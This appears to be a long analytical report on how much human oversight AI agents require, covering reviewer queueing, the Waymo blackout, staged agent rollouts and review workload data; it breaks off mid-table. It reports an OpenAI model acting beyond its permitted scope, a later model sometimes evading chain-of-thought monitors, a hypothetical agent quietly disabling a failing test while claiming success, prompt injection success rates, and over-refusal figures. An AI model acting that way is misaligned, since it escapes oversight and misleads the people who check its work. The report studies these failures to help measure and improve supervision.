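The queueing model assumes that agents' requests are independent of one another. If a server from which the agents download software packages fails, 100 of the 200 agents might stop at the same time to ask what to do. The eight reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour, but the usual 100 an hour keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes about five hours to clear. A request that arrives just after the failure waits roughly 50 minutes.

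The last column of this table shows how long the backlog lasts if half the agents each make one extra request at the same time.

| Agents | Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait in normal running | Time to clear the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 67% | 8 minutes | 2 hours |
| 25 | 1 | 83% | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| 28 | 1 | 93% | 56 minutes | 14 hours |
| 200 | 10 | 67% | 0.2 minutes | 2 hours |
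| 200 | 8 | 83% | 1.6 minutes | 5 hours |
| 200 | 7 | 95% | 10 minutes | 20 hours |

Sharing reviewers greatly shortens the everyday wait but doesn't speed up recovery from a surge that affects the same share of all the agents. At 83% utilisation, one reviewer with 25 agents and eight reviewers with 200 agents both need five hours to recover from such a surge. Only spare capacity shortens the recovery, and a company loses spare capacity if it responds to the short everyday waits by employing fewer reviewers. Going from ten reviewers to eight adds less than a minute and a half to the average wait, which hardly anyone would notice, but it adds three hours to the recovery from the next surge.

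Whetten and colleagues offer some evidence that spare capacity is useful on ordinary days too. In the condition with both bombs and mines, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people who worked alone, and felt 27% less time pressure. Each person in a pair also kept over 35% fewer robots active. Pairs did not find more explosives per person. If anything they found fewer, which Whetten and colleagues attribute to the limited number left to find. The experiment supports the idea that sharing a task leaves people with spare attention, but it doesn't show what they would have achieved with it.

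### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where the robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars. When one of Waymo's cars meets an ambiguous situation, it can request information or advice from a remote worker, but its software determines whether to use the answer.

A Waymo car treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and can cross on its own, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power outage one Saturday. The outage also caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed.

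The consequences came out at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a city supervisor at the hearing described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

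SFCTA also puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. This is more likely a count of stops than of cars, since Fortune reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in San Francisco. San Francisco's agencies conceded in a filing to the state regulator that their records could not fully show how the cars affected the emergency response.

The outage also overloaded a second queue. Waymo runs a telephone hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews who need a car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Both queues fill up together in a blackout, because stalled cars need advice from the remote staff and also lead emergency services to call the hotline. A planner who estimated the queues separately might have missed this and expected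 one to be quiet while the other was busy.

### How a cheap safeguard became a bottleneck

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", and that they had worked in smaller outages. The checks were reasonable at the time. They had a person look at an unusual junction before the car entered it, and a small fleet would only occasionally send a request about a dead traffic light, which a worker would answer in seconds.

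As the fleet grew, failed traffic lights probably still created little review work on an ordinary day, since they are rare. But one blackout could affect more cars. Average utilisation would not have shown this risk, because requests caused by failed lights contributed almost nothing to the average.

A rough calculation suggests that the total amount of work was not the main difficulty. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, the requests would have taken 58 hours of work. Seventy workers, about the number Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later, could have done that in 50 minutes. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long they took, so both are guesses. But if the guesses are roughly right, the requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than usual, or reached only some of the staff. Remote workers are allowed to answer only the types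 of request for which Waymo has certified them, so some of them may have been unable to help with a surge of one type.

Outside experts disagree with Waymo mainly about who was to blame for what happened. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called it an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. He thought the company had been unable to help so many cars at once, and that the cars' software had not failed. He also thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo suspended it on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

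Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, considers several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculates that Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting, queueing and assigning requests beyond its staff's capacity, which could have made delays grow more than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival might have left a car with an answer but no way to move. Unlike the 100 extra requests in the queueing example, delayed requests in San Francisco could have led to more requests, because a car that waited too long could block the car behind it, which might then have needed help too.

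Smith also says that cars and remote staff may have lost contact. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay came from each cause. Extra staff would not have helped any cars that couldn't reach them.

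### Waymo's remedies and what they change

Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This lowers the requests per car in the load formula during the events when requests pile up. It looks like the most effective of the measures, but it removes some of the human checks that the company once thought prudent, and Waymo has not published evidence on how safe the crossings are without them.

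At the hearing, Waymo apologised and listed other measures, including more training for hotline staff and a triage system for deciding which problems to deal with first. Triage does not reduce the total work, but it could get a car out of an ambulance's way sooner. The company declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it has per car, or when it would have more capacity.

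Pausing the service also reduces requests, but only if the cars can get out of the way. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. A plan that uses a halt as a safeguard should allow for the work the halt creates, which for robotaxis includes sending people to fetch stranded cars.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should go further and, after a mishandled blackout, require some proof that the company could cope with an earthquake. This seems fair, since more normal driving will not provide that proof. A drill in which many cars request help at once would test the queue directly, and a company could hold one before each fleet expansion.

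### What the staffing ratios can and can't tell

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week with about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each worker on duty.

The ratio of 3,000 cars to 70 workers is a poor benchmark for other kinds of agents. The 3,000 cars include any that are parked or charging, and the 70 workers include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the emergency services. That team may spend most of its time on work unrelated to advising cars.

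A slightly better measure is human time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, even if nobody took a break. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of the same date that requests last seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of them before a worker answers. Requests have also grown more slowly than miles driven because the software has improved.

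If that is right, Waymo can expand its fleet faster than its remote staff during normal operation. Outsiders cannot check this because McNamara withheld the request rate and the staffing ratio as trade secrets. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies that develop autonomous vehicles, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Without the request rate, we cannot tell from a ratio of 43 to 1 whether staff are mostly idle or nearly overwhelmed.

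The load formula doesn't measure the quality of answers, and a quick answer can be wrong. The same report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. If the worker had spent longer on the request, the load would have been slightly higher, but the answer might have been better.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its reply to the senator that it monitors the utilisation of its remote staff in real time. If the load gets too high, it calls in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This practice may be more useful to copy than any ratio, and it is close to the limit on reviewers' load that Reid and colleagues recommend for software agents. However, Zoox gave no threshold, and cutting availability works only if it happens early, because cars already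 on the road still need help once a surge has started.

### Where the comparison with software agents fails

The blackout is an example of a surge with a shared cause. Software agents are prone to such surges because a company's agents often use the same model, tools and permission settings. An expired password, a failed server or a new model version that generates more questions can affect all of them at once. Agents can also be added much faster than cars, so their number can jump by a hundred within minutes.

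Waiting is usually safer for a coding agent than for a car, however, because the agent mostly delays its own task, while a stalled car blocks the road. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave a shop unable to take orders. Organisations can reduce this risk by having agents ask before they begin such a step, when nothing depends on a quick reply.

The large benefit from sharing reviewers may not carry over either. A remote worker can give useful advice within seconds about a junction they have never seen, but most of the stops Anthropic recorded for Claude Code needed someone who knew the project. If only one of the eight reviewers knows whether the shop allows customers to combine discount codes, the other seven can't shorten that agent's wait. The company then has closer to eight separate queues, and with 25 agents per reviewer, a realistic estimate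 of the wait is nearer 20 minutes than 1.6.

On the other hand, software makes it easier to answer many requests with one decision. Each dark junction in San Francisco had its own traffic, so each confirmation had to be checked separately. But when 100 coding agents stop because the same server has failed, one reviewer can tell them all to pause until it is back. This turns five hours of backlog into a few minutes of work, provided that the system groups the requests and shows them to the reviewer as one case. Some requests will only look alike. For example, an agent that was partway through an update may need different instructions, and the reviewer has to be able to see that before sending the same answer to all of them.

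## What do limited rollouts reveal that tests before launch miss?

Any estimate of oversight load depends on knowing what kinds of problems the agents will cause. In 2026, OpenAI gave a long-running model to some of its own employees. Its tests had missed the behaviour that mattered most, and the fixes created a new kind of review work.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it took actions outside its permitted scope.

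The model's persistence was part of the cause. OpenAI explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept trying. Stopping had worked as an unplanned form of escalation, because the user heard about the problem before much had happened. A team that judged the new model by how rarely it came back for help might have concluded that it needed less supervision.

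OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made its behaviour safer in real use. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them. It added the session monitor described earlier and gave users a better view of what the agent had done.

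Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI said it had not observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

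This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no numbers for the rerun and notes that the model does not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour each time. The rerun also provides little evidence about oversight load, because it used situations where something had gone wrong. It could show how much the monitor missed but not how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work, so a monitor that paused every session would have scored perfectly.

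Employees who regained access to the model had to find out about the interruptions for themselves. OpenAI made its first safeguards deliberately conservative and later tuned them, which suggests that false alarms were a noticeable burden. Its post doesn't report the number of interruptions or reviewer hours, although the company has published some alert counts for its internal coding agents. OpenAI says the tuning does not weaken the safeguards, but an outsider would need data on false alarms and on actions the safeguards missed, from before and after each change, to check that.

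### Why a whole run is harder to review than one action

Suppose the online shop's agent is fixing the discount bug and one test keeps failing. The agent moves the test into a folder for slow tests, which seems reasonable because the test takes a minute to run. An hour later it changes a setting so that slow tests run only at weekends, which saves everyone time. Then it reports that all the tests pass. A reviewer who saw either change alone would probably approve it. Only someone who remembered the failing test would notice that the two changes together had, in effect, switched it off.

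OpenAI also learned from its own model that checking one action at a time can let through every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole. The monitor therefore has to assess where the sequence is heading. Software can do this for hundreds of steps, but when it raises an alert, a person has to understand those same steps to decide whether the alert is right.

A rough calculation suggests that false alarms could take much longer to review when agents work in longer runs. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 actions, and a reviewer needs five seconds to read each action that came before the alarm. If an agent takes 600 actions, the monitor raises 0.6 false alarms on average, whether those actions are split into thirty short tasks or taken in one long run. When an alarm occurs in a 20-action task, the reviewer has about ten actions to read on average, which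 takes less than a minute. In the 600-action run, the reviewer has about 300 to read, which takes 25 minutes. The long run therefore requires about thirty times as much reading for the same number of actions and alarms.

A real reviewer would skim the session, and a good display would help, but they could still easily miss the switched-off test. It also matters who gets the alert. OpenAI sends it to the user, who at least knows what they asked for but, after several hours on other work, may know almost nothing about what the agent has done. A central security team would have to learn both what the user asked for and what the agent did.

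An extreme case of this reading problem arose in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation rather than a staged release. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and many of them attacked the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had so much to read that they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable.

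The record of a run may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. It can also sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it does not show that Astra hides things in ordinary work. Still, a person who relies on the written reasoning to understand a long run would have less information.

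### Four public rollouts

Public releases of agents have also started small. The table draws on the companies' own announcements: OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), *ChatGPT agent* (2025, release notes), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

| Rollout | Who got access | What the agent could do | What allowed expansion | Human workload reported? |
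|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US | Use a web browser, for example to fill in forms or order groceries | OpenAI's confidence in its "safety and usability at scale" | No |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, then Enterprise and Edu three weeks later | Browse, run code, edit spreadsheets, and read connected email and files | The release notes give no condition | No |
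| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | Click, type and fill in forms in the user's browser | Testing against more kinds of attack, with success rates "much closer to zero" | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A limited set of organisations, then paying ChatGPT users and developers within about a week | Write code and operate ordinary desktop applications | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm | No |

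None of these conditions includes a published threshold for moving to the next stage. Anthropic came closest by saying it would measure the success rate of prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions for the agent in a web page or email. In 123 test cases, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic considered the lower rate acceptable for 1,000 volunteers but too high for general release, and did not say what rate general release would require.

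Anthropic ran a pilot because internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the forms malicious content takes in practice. It also hoped to learn how users want to control the agent's permissions, which would directly affect oversight load. However, it asked for testers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical. Those people may well accept more prompts, or read them less carefully, than an accounts department would.

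OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) illustrates what a company tends to know before launch. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and the model made 13 mistakes. A person could undo eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With so few tasks, the true rate of these worse mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 11%.

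OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask for confirmation. In another test, of 607 tasks, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. That figure doesn't include how often it asked unnecessarily, and unnecessary prompts can make up much of a user's load. Counting prompts in ordinary use is the only way to find out how often this happens.

Operator's oversight load was predictable on sensitive sites such as email, where the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. An hour of the agent's work there took an hour of a person's attention, which limited each person to one agent at a time. That limit may be sensible for a first stage, but it reveals little about how much supervision the agent would need without it.

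### When a stage changes more than its users

Only Pro subscribers could use Operator for almost six months. During that time, OpenAI replaced its model with a version of o3, a stronger reasoning model, and VentureBeat noted that access remained limited to Pro. Experience gained in January was therefore with a different agent from the one people used later.

OpenAI made more changes at the next stage, in July 2025, when it folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and opened it to Plus and Team subscribers on the same day. The new agent could also run code and connect to outside data sources such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Because the user base, permissions and task types all expanded together, it would have been hard to tell whether new users or new tools had caused any rise in prompts or mistakes per task.

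OpenAI limited each user to a monthly allowance of agent messages, which the news site The Decoder reported as 400 for Pro subscribers and 40 for Plus and Team. The company probably did this to control computing costs, but a message cap also limits the oversight load per user, and an organisation could set one for that reason.

Astra's rollout was faster, and its first stage had a different aim. OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That gives defenders a head start, but a few days would hardly be enough to measure how much supervision the model needs. OpenAI's staff had used Astra for weeks before the launch, so the company may have a better estimate than it has published.

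OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user may have to review an action before the task continues. For developers who use the API to build Astra into their own software, the task just stops. A company that runs agents overnight this way would need its own system to detect the stop and decide what to do, or it would find the work unfinished in the morning.

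OpenAI also leaves much of the staging to its customers. Enterprise access to Astra is off by default, and administrators can start with a few approved websites and applications and add more over time. This seems right, since a hospital and a marketing agency will have very different oversight loads. But OpenAI does not say in its announcement what administrators should measure before they widen access.

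Companies tend to start with cautious settings in these first stages and relax them later, which complicates any forecast of the oversight load. Operator wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests in one standard test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI also expected Astra's cyber safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. A customer who measures the load in the first month is therefore measuring it under settings that the supplier plans to change. The load per task may well fall later, but that may be because the agent now does things that it used to ask about.

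### Does fixing the failures fix the cause?

OpenAI argues that its July experience supports iterative deployment, because test conditions never perfectly match real use and no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Limited access let the company find the gaps and fix them before more people had the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and for its candour. He also accepts that small steps in capability can give early warning before a catastrophe, but he objects to the repairs. He thinks the model put finishing its task ahead of its instructions and its user's obvious wishes, and that OpenAI mostly got better at catching the results. Training the model to remember instructions may have helped somewhat, but he doubts that forgetting was the real problem. He writes that a company that keeps patching marginal issues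 is "sitting on a time bomb", because smarter models will do things that its monitors were not designed to handle.

The disagreement is about whether the repairs work for failures that nobody has seen yet. Evaluations drawn from past incidents cannot settle this alone, because a model trained until it passes them may have lost the underlying tendency or may only have learned to behave in those situations. Developers could test this by keeping some kinds of failure out of the training and then checking whether those had become rarer too. OpenAI does not report doing this. It does say that better results on the new evaluations went with safer behaviour in use, which is some evidence for a real repair, but it gives no figures.

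In a simulation with over 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that developers can make such behaviour less common, though they have not eliminated it. The simulation did not directly test the July repairs, because Astra is a different model from the one OpenAI paused.

The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones to learn what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Each investigation would take skilled people a good deal of time but would be done only once, whereas monitoring takes time for as long as the behaviour continues.

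The work of reviewing alerts grows with the rollout. If one run in 200 goes outside its permitted scope and the monitor catches every case, someone has to judge one such alert every two days at 100 runs a day. At 20,000 runs a day, there are 100 alerts a day. If each takes 25 minutes to understand, reviewing them takes about 42 hours of work a day, not counting false alarms. Training that halves the rate saves about 21 of those hours, but the workload returns to 42 hours if the number of runs doubles.

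## How is the oversight load measured after launch?

After launch, an organisation can replace the guesses in the planner's calculation with records. Agent software can log every prompt, question and interruption, so these are easy to count. Reviewers' time is harder to measure, because a log shows when someone clicked "approve" but not how long they spent reviewing first. Most published figures are therefore counts, which can fall even when reviewers are doing more work.

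### The measures and what they miss

The online shop could follow its bug-fixing agents with these measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per session | Approval prompts divided by sessions | Whether anyone reads the prompts |
| Escalation rate | Share of tasks that lead to an escalation | Cases that a person should have seen and didn't |
| Interruption rate | Share of turns that a person cuts short | Time spent watching an agent that needs no correction |
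| Handling time | Working minutes per case | Whether the decision was right |
| Backlog age | How long waiting cases have been waiting | Cases that went around the queue |
| Override rate | Share of proposals that reviewers reject or change | Mistakes that reviewers let through |
| Reviewer hours per completed task | All oversight time divided by the tasks that people accept as finished | Repairs to faults that come to light later |

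The override rate is easy to misread because it depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how many of its mistakes reviewers catch. If reviewers reject or change 2% of an agent's proposals, the agent may be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers may catch every mistake, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and they may catch a fifth. Evaluators can distinguish these cases with planted-error tests, but not by recording overrides for longer.

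People often confuse handling time with elapsed time. A change that arrives at 5 p.m. and is approved at 9 a.m. the next day has waited 16 hours but may have needed six minutes of work.

Interruption rates also depend on the unit used to measure them. If turns become three times as long and the share that people interrupt doubles, interruptions per hour of the agent's work still fall by a third. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* groups turns into sessions to analyse supervision, because sessions match up more naturally with records of finished work. It combines usage data from Claude Code with activity on GitHub, a site where many developers store and share code, which shows that researchers outside Anthropic can also collect this kind of evidence.

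Reviewer hours per completed task comes closest to what a planner needs, but none of the studies below measures it. In the earlier example with twenty developers, each task took 19 minutes of human time, including the security team's alerts. If the developers throw away the work from one task in five, each completed task takes nearly 24 minutes. To get the real figure, the company would have to ask reviewers to record their time, perhaps for one week in each stage.

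### How supervision changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study draws on two kinds of data. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. For agents that customers build through its API (the service that lets other software use Claude), it sees only single actions, which it can't reliably join into sessions.

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with nobody approving each action. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

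Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred. The count doesn't show how closely experienced users watched the 91 turns in a hundred they didn't interrupt, because it doesn't distinguish a user who followed the whole turn and was satisfied from one who wasn't watching.

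The two trends can also cancel out. Take a hypothetical session with ten turns that would produce 20 approval prompts without auto-approval, and assume each prompt takes the user half a minute and each interruption takes five. When the auto-approved share rises from 20% to 40%, the average session drops from 16 prompts to 12, which saves two minutes. When interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, the average session gains 0.4 interruptions, which adds two minutes. A company that tracked only prompts would report an improvement, even though the user spends the same total time on prompts and interruptions, before counting any extra time spent watching.

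Some of the change may come from who the experienced users are. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who disliked the agent, or who wanted to check everything it did, may have stopped using it long before that. Manual approval was also the default, so part of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

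The agent also adds to the oversight load. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its stops increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. This seems good, but it means a new model version could change the number of questions even if the users and their tasks stayed the same.

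### What the 73% figure covers

Anthropic found that 73% of actions by agents built through the API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

Claude produced these labels, and Anthropic's researchers checked some by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a transcript as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a message that the agent is only sorting, from a customer who isn't supervising the agent. The 73% is therefore best read as an upper limit, as are the earlier figures of 87% for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones.

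Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of oversight load, because "in some way" can cover very different amounts of work. The data also come from one provider, include actions that were probably tests, and lean heavily towards software engineering, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects that people may hand over control more slowly in fields such as law or medicine, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

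The study also predates the August 2026 switch to auto mode, which has very likely reduced prompts per session. Such a drop would not show that users trust the agent more. A company with records from before and after the switch would have to treat them as two separate series.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Its data support part of this, since many users give up step-by-step approval when they can. But Anthropic sells the agents that would face such a requirement, and the study doesn't compare how many harmful actions people stop under each approach.

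### When fewer interventions add up to more work

Anthropic's own staff also needed to intervene less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Interventions per session fell by 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. However, people tend to use an agent more when it needs less help. If a company went from 1,000 sessions a week to 2,000 over the same period, its weekly interventions would rise by 22%, from 5,400 to 6,600. Any growth in sessions above 64% would increase the total. Anthropic doesn't report how many internal sessions it had, so its total interventions may have risen or fallen.

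Whether an extra 22% matters depends on who runs the additional sessions. If the number of users doubles, each person handles 39% fewer interventions than before. If the same people each run twice as many sessions, each handles 22% more interventions.

The remaining interventions may also take longer, because a better agent solves the easy problems itself. If the average intervention went from three minutes to four, the oversight load of the company in the example would rise 63%, from 270 hours a week to 440. The four-minute figure is a guess, and counting interventions would not show whether it is right.

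### What an alert count leaves out

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and that about 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity. That is roughly seven alerts a day, from fewer than one run in 10,000. If each alert took 25 minutes to understand, as in the earlier example, they would take one person about three hours a day, which is a very small load for a company with that many agents at work.

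An alert count measures the work that the monitor sends to people. It depends on how often agents do something wrong, how much of that the monitor detects, and how often it raises a false alarm, so a low count doesn't show that the agents rarely misbehave. OpenAI could cut the load in half by making the monitor less sensitive, without changing how the agents behave.

To learn what a monitor missed, reviewers have to read runs it did not flag. If one in 10,000 of the unflagged runs in a set of 20 million deserved an alert, the monitor would have missed about 2,000 cases, twice as many as it caught. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged runs at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. To be 95% confident that the missed rate was below one in 10,000, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find no missed cases. At five minutes each, this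 would take 2,500 hours, six times as long as reviewing all the alerts.

A company can reduce the oversight load by reading the riskiest runs first, such as those that touched customer data or passwords. Reviewers find more problems per hour this way, but the sample is a less reliable guide to how common problems are overall.

Alerts are also only part of the load. OpenAI's count doesn't include the time its engineers spent answering the agents' questions, correcting them midway or reading the code they wrote. In the planner's example, alerts took one minute out of 19.

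### From approving actions to reviewing results

Final review took 12 of those 19 minutes, and removing approval prompts does not shorten it. Each developer in the example spent 90 minutes a day supervising five tasks. Removing all the prompts would save each developer ten minutes a day. If developers then started twice as many tasks because the agent no longer stopped for approval, they would each spend 160 minutes a day on supervision, mostly reviewing finished work.

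In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, across 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI coding tools without a spending limit.

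In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The firm labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026. AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for about a 1.46-fold increase, and other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

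Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The next table converts the shares reported by He and colleagues into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the rollout. The counts are approximate because the shares are rounded.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
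| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An automated reviewer checked it | 19 | 260 |

The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. About four-fifths of the additional human reviews were silent approvals.

A reviewer can read a small change properly and approve it without comment. Half of all pull requests got a silent approval even before the rollout. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful comments and given the rest of the new work a lighter check. Because He and colleagues did not measure reading time, it remains possible that more of the changes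 needed no comment.

### What happened to review times

AI-authored pull requests waited about 15% longer than others for their first human review, and then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. These comparisons are between pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments but did not need more rounds of revision.

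These figures measure elapsed time, so they do not show that reviewers worked 20% longer on each change. Reviewers may have found the code harder to understand, or been busy with other pull requests. He and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, a shortage of review capacity. They also note that the firm later began approving some changes automatically, which shortened many waits and probably makes their estimate too low.

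They also had to exclude automated reviewers, which produced about 38% of the review records and can respond within seconds, when measuring the wait for a human reviewer. If they had measured the time to the first response of any kind, the wait would have seemed to disappear just as human reviewers were falling behind.

The firm's backlog shows a second way a measure can improve while the underlying problem remains. In 2025, the time from first recorded change to merging rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. This threshold fell back in early 2026. For pull requests with a commented human review, however, it peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall merge times fell because fewer changes went through careful human review. Backlog age is therefore informative only alongside the share of cases that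 enter the queue.

### Did the quality of the code hold up?

The firm's usual indicators showed no clear sign of a problem. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-authored pull request, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that they were busier in general rather than having more mistakes to fix.

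He and colleagues call the share of pull requests that developers merged essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. That drop could matter to reviewers, because at those rates a developer would have gone from about two unmerged pull requests a month to between six and seven. Some of these were probably still open when the study ended, but reviewers may have spent time on many of the others, and a count of merged changes doesn't include that time.

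These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret them the same way. They would not reveal a slow increase in outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. The merge rate is a particularly weak sign of quality here because the firm changed who approves merges.

### Does more code become more software?

If people limit how much of the agents' work an organisation can use, output should rise less than the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this effect among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately.

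With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers' output rose by these amounts:

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
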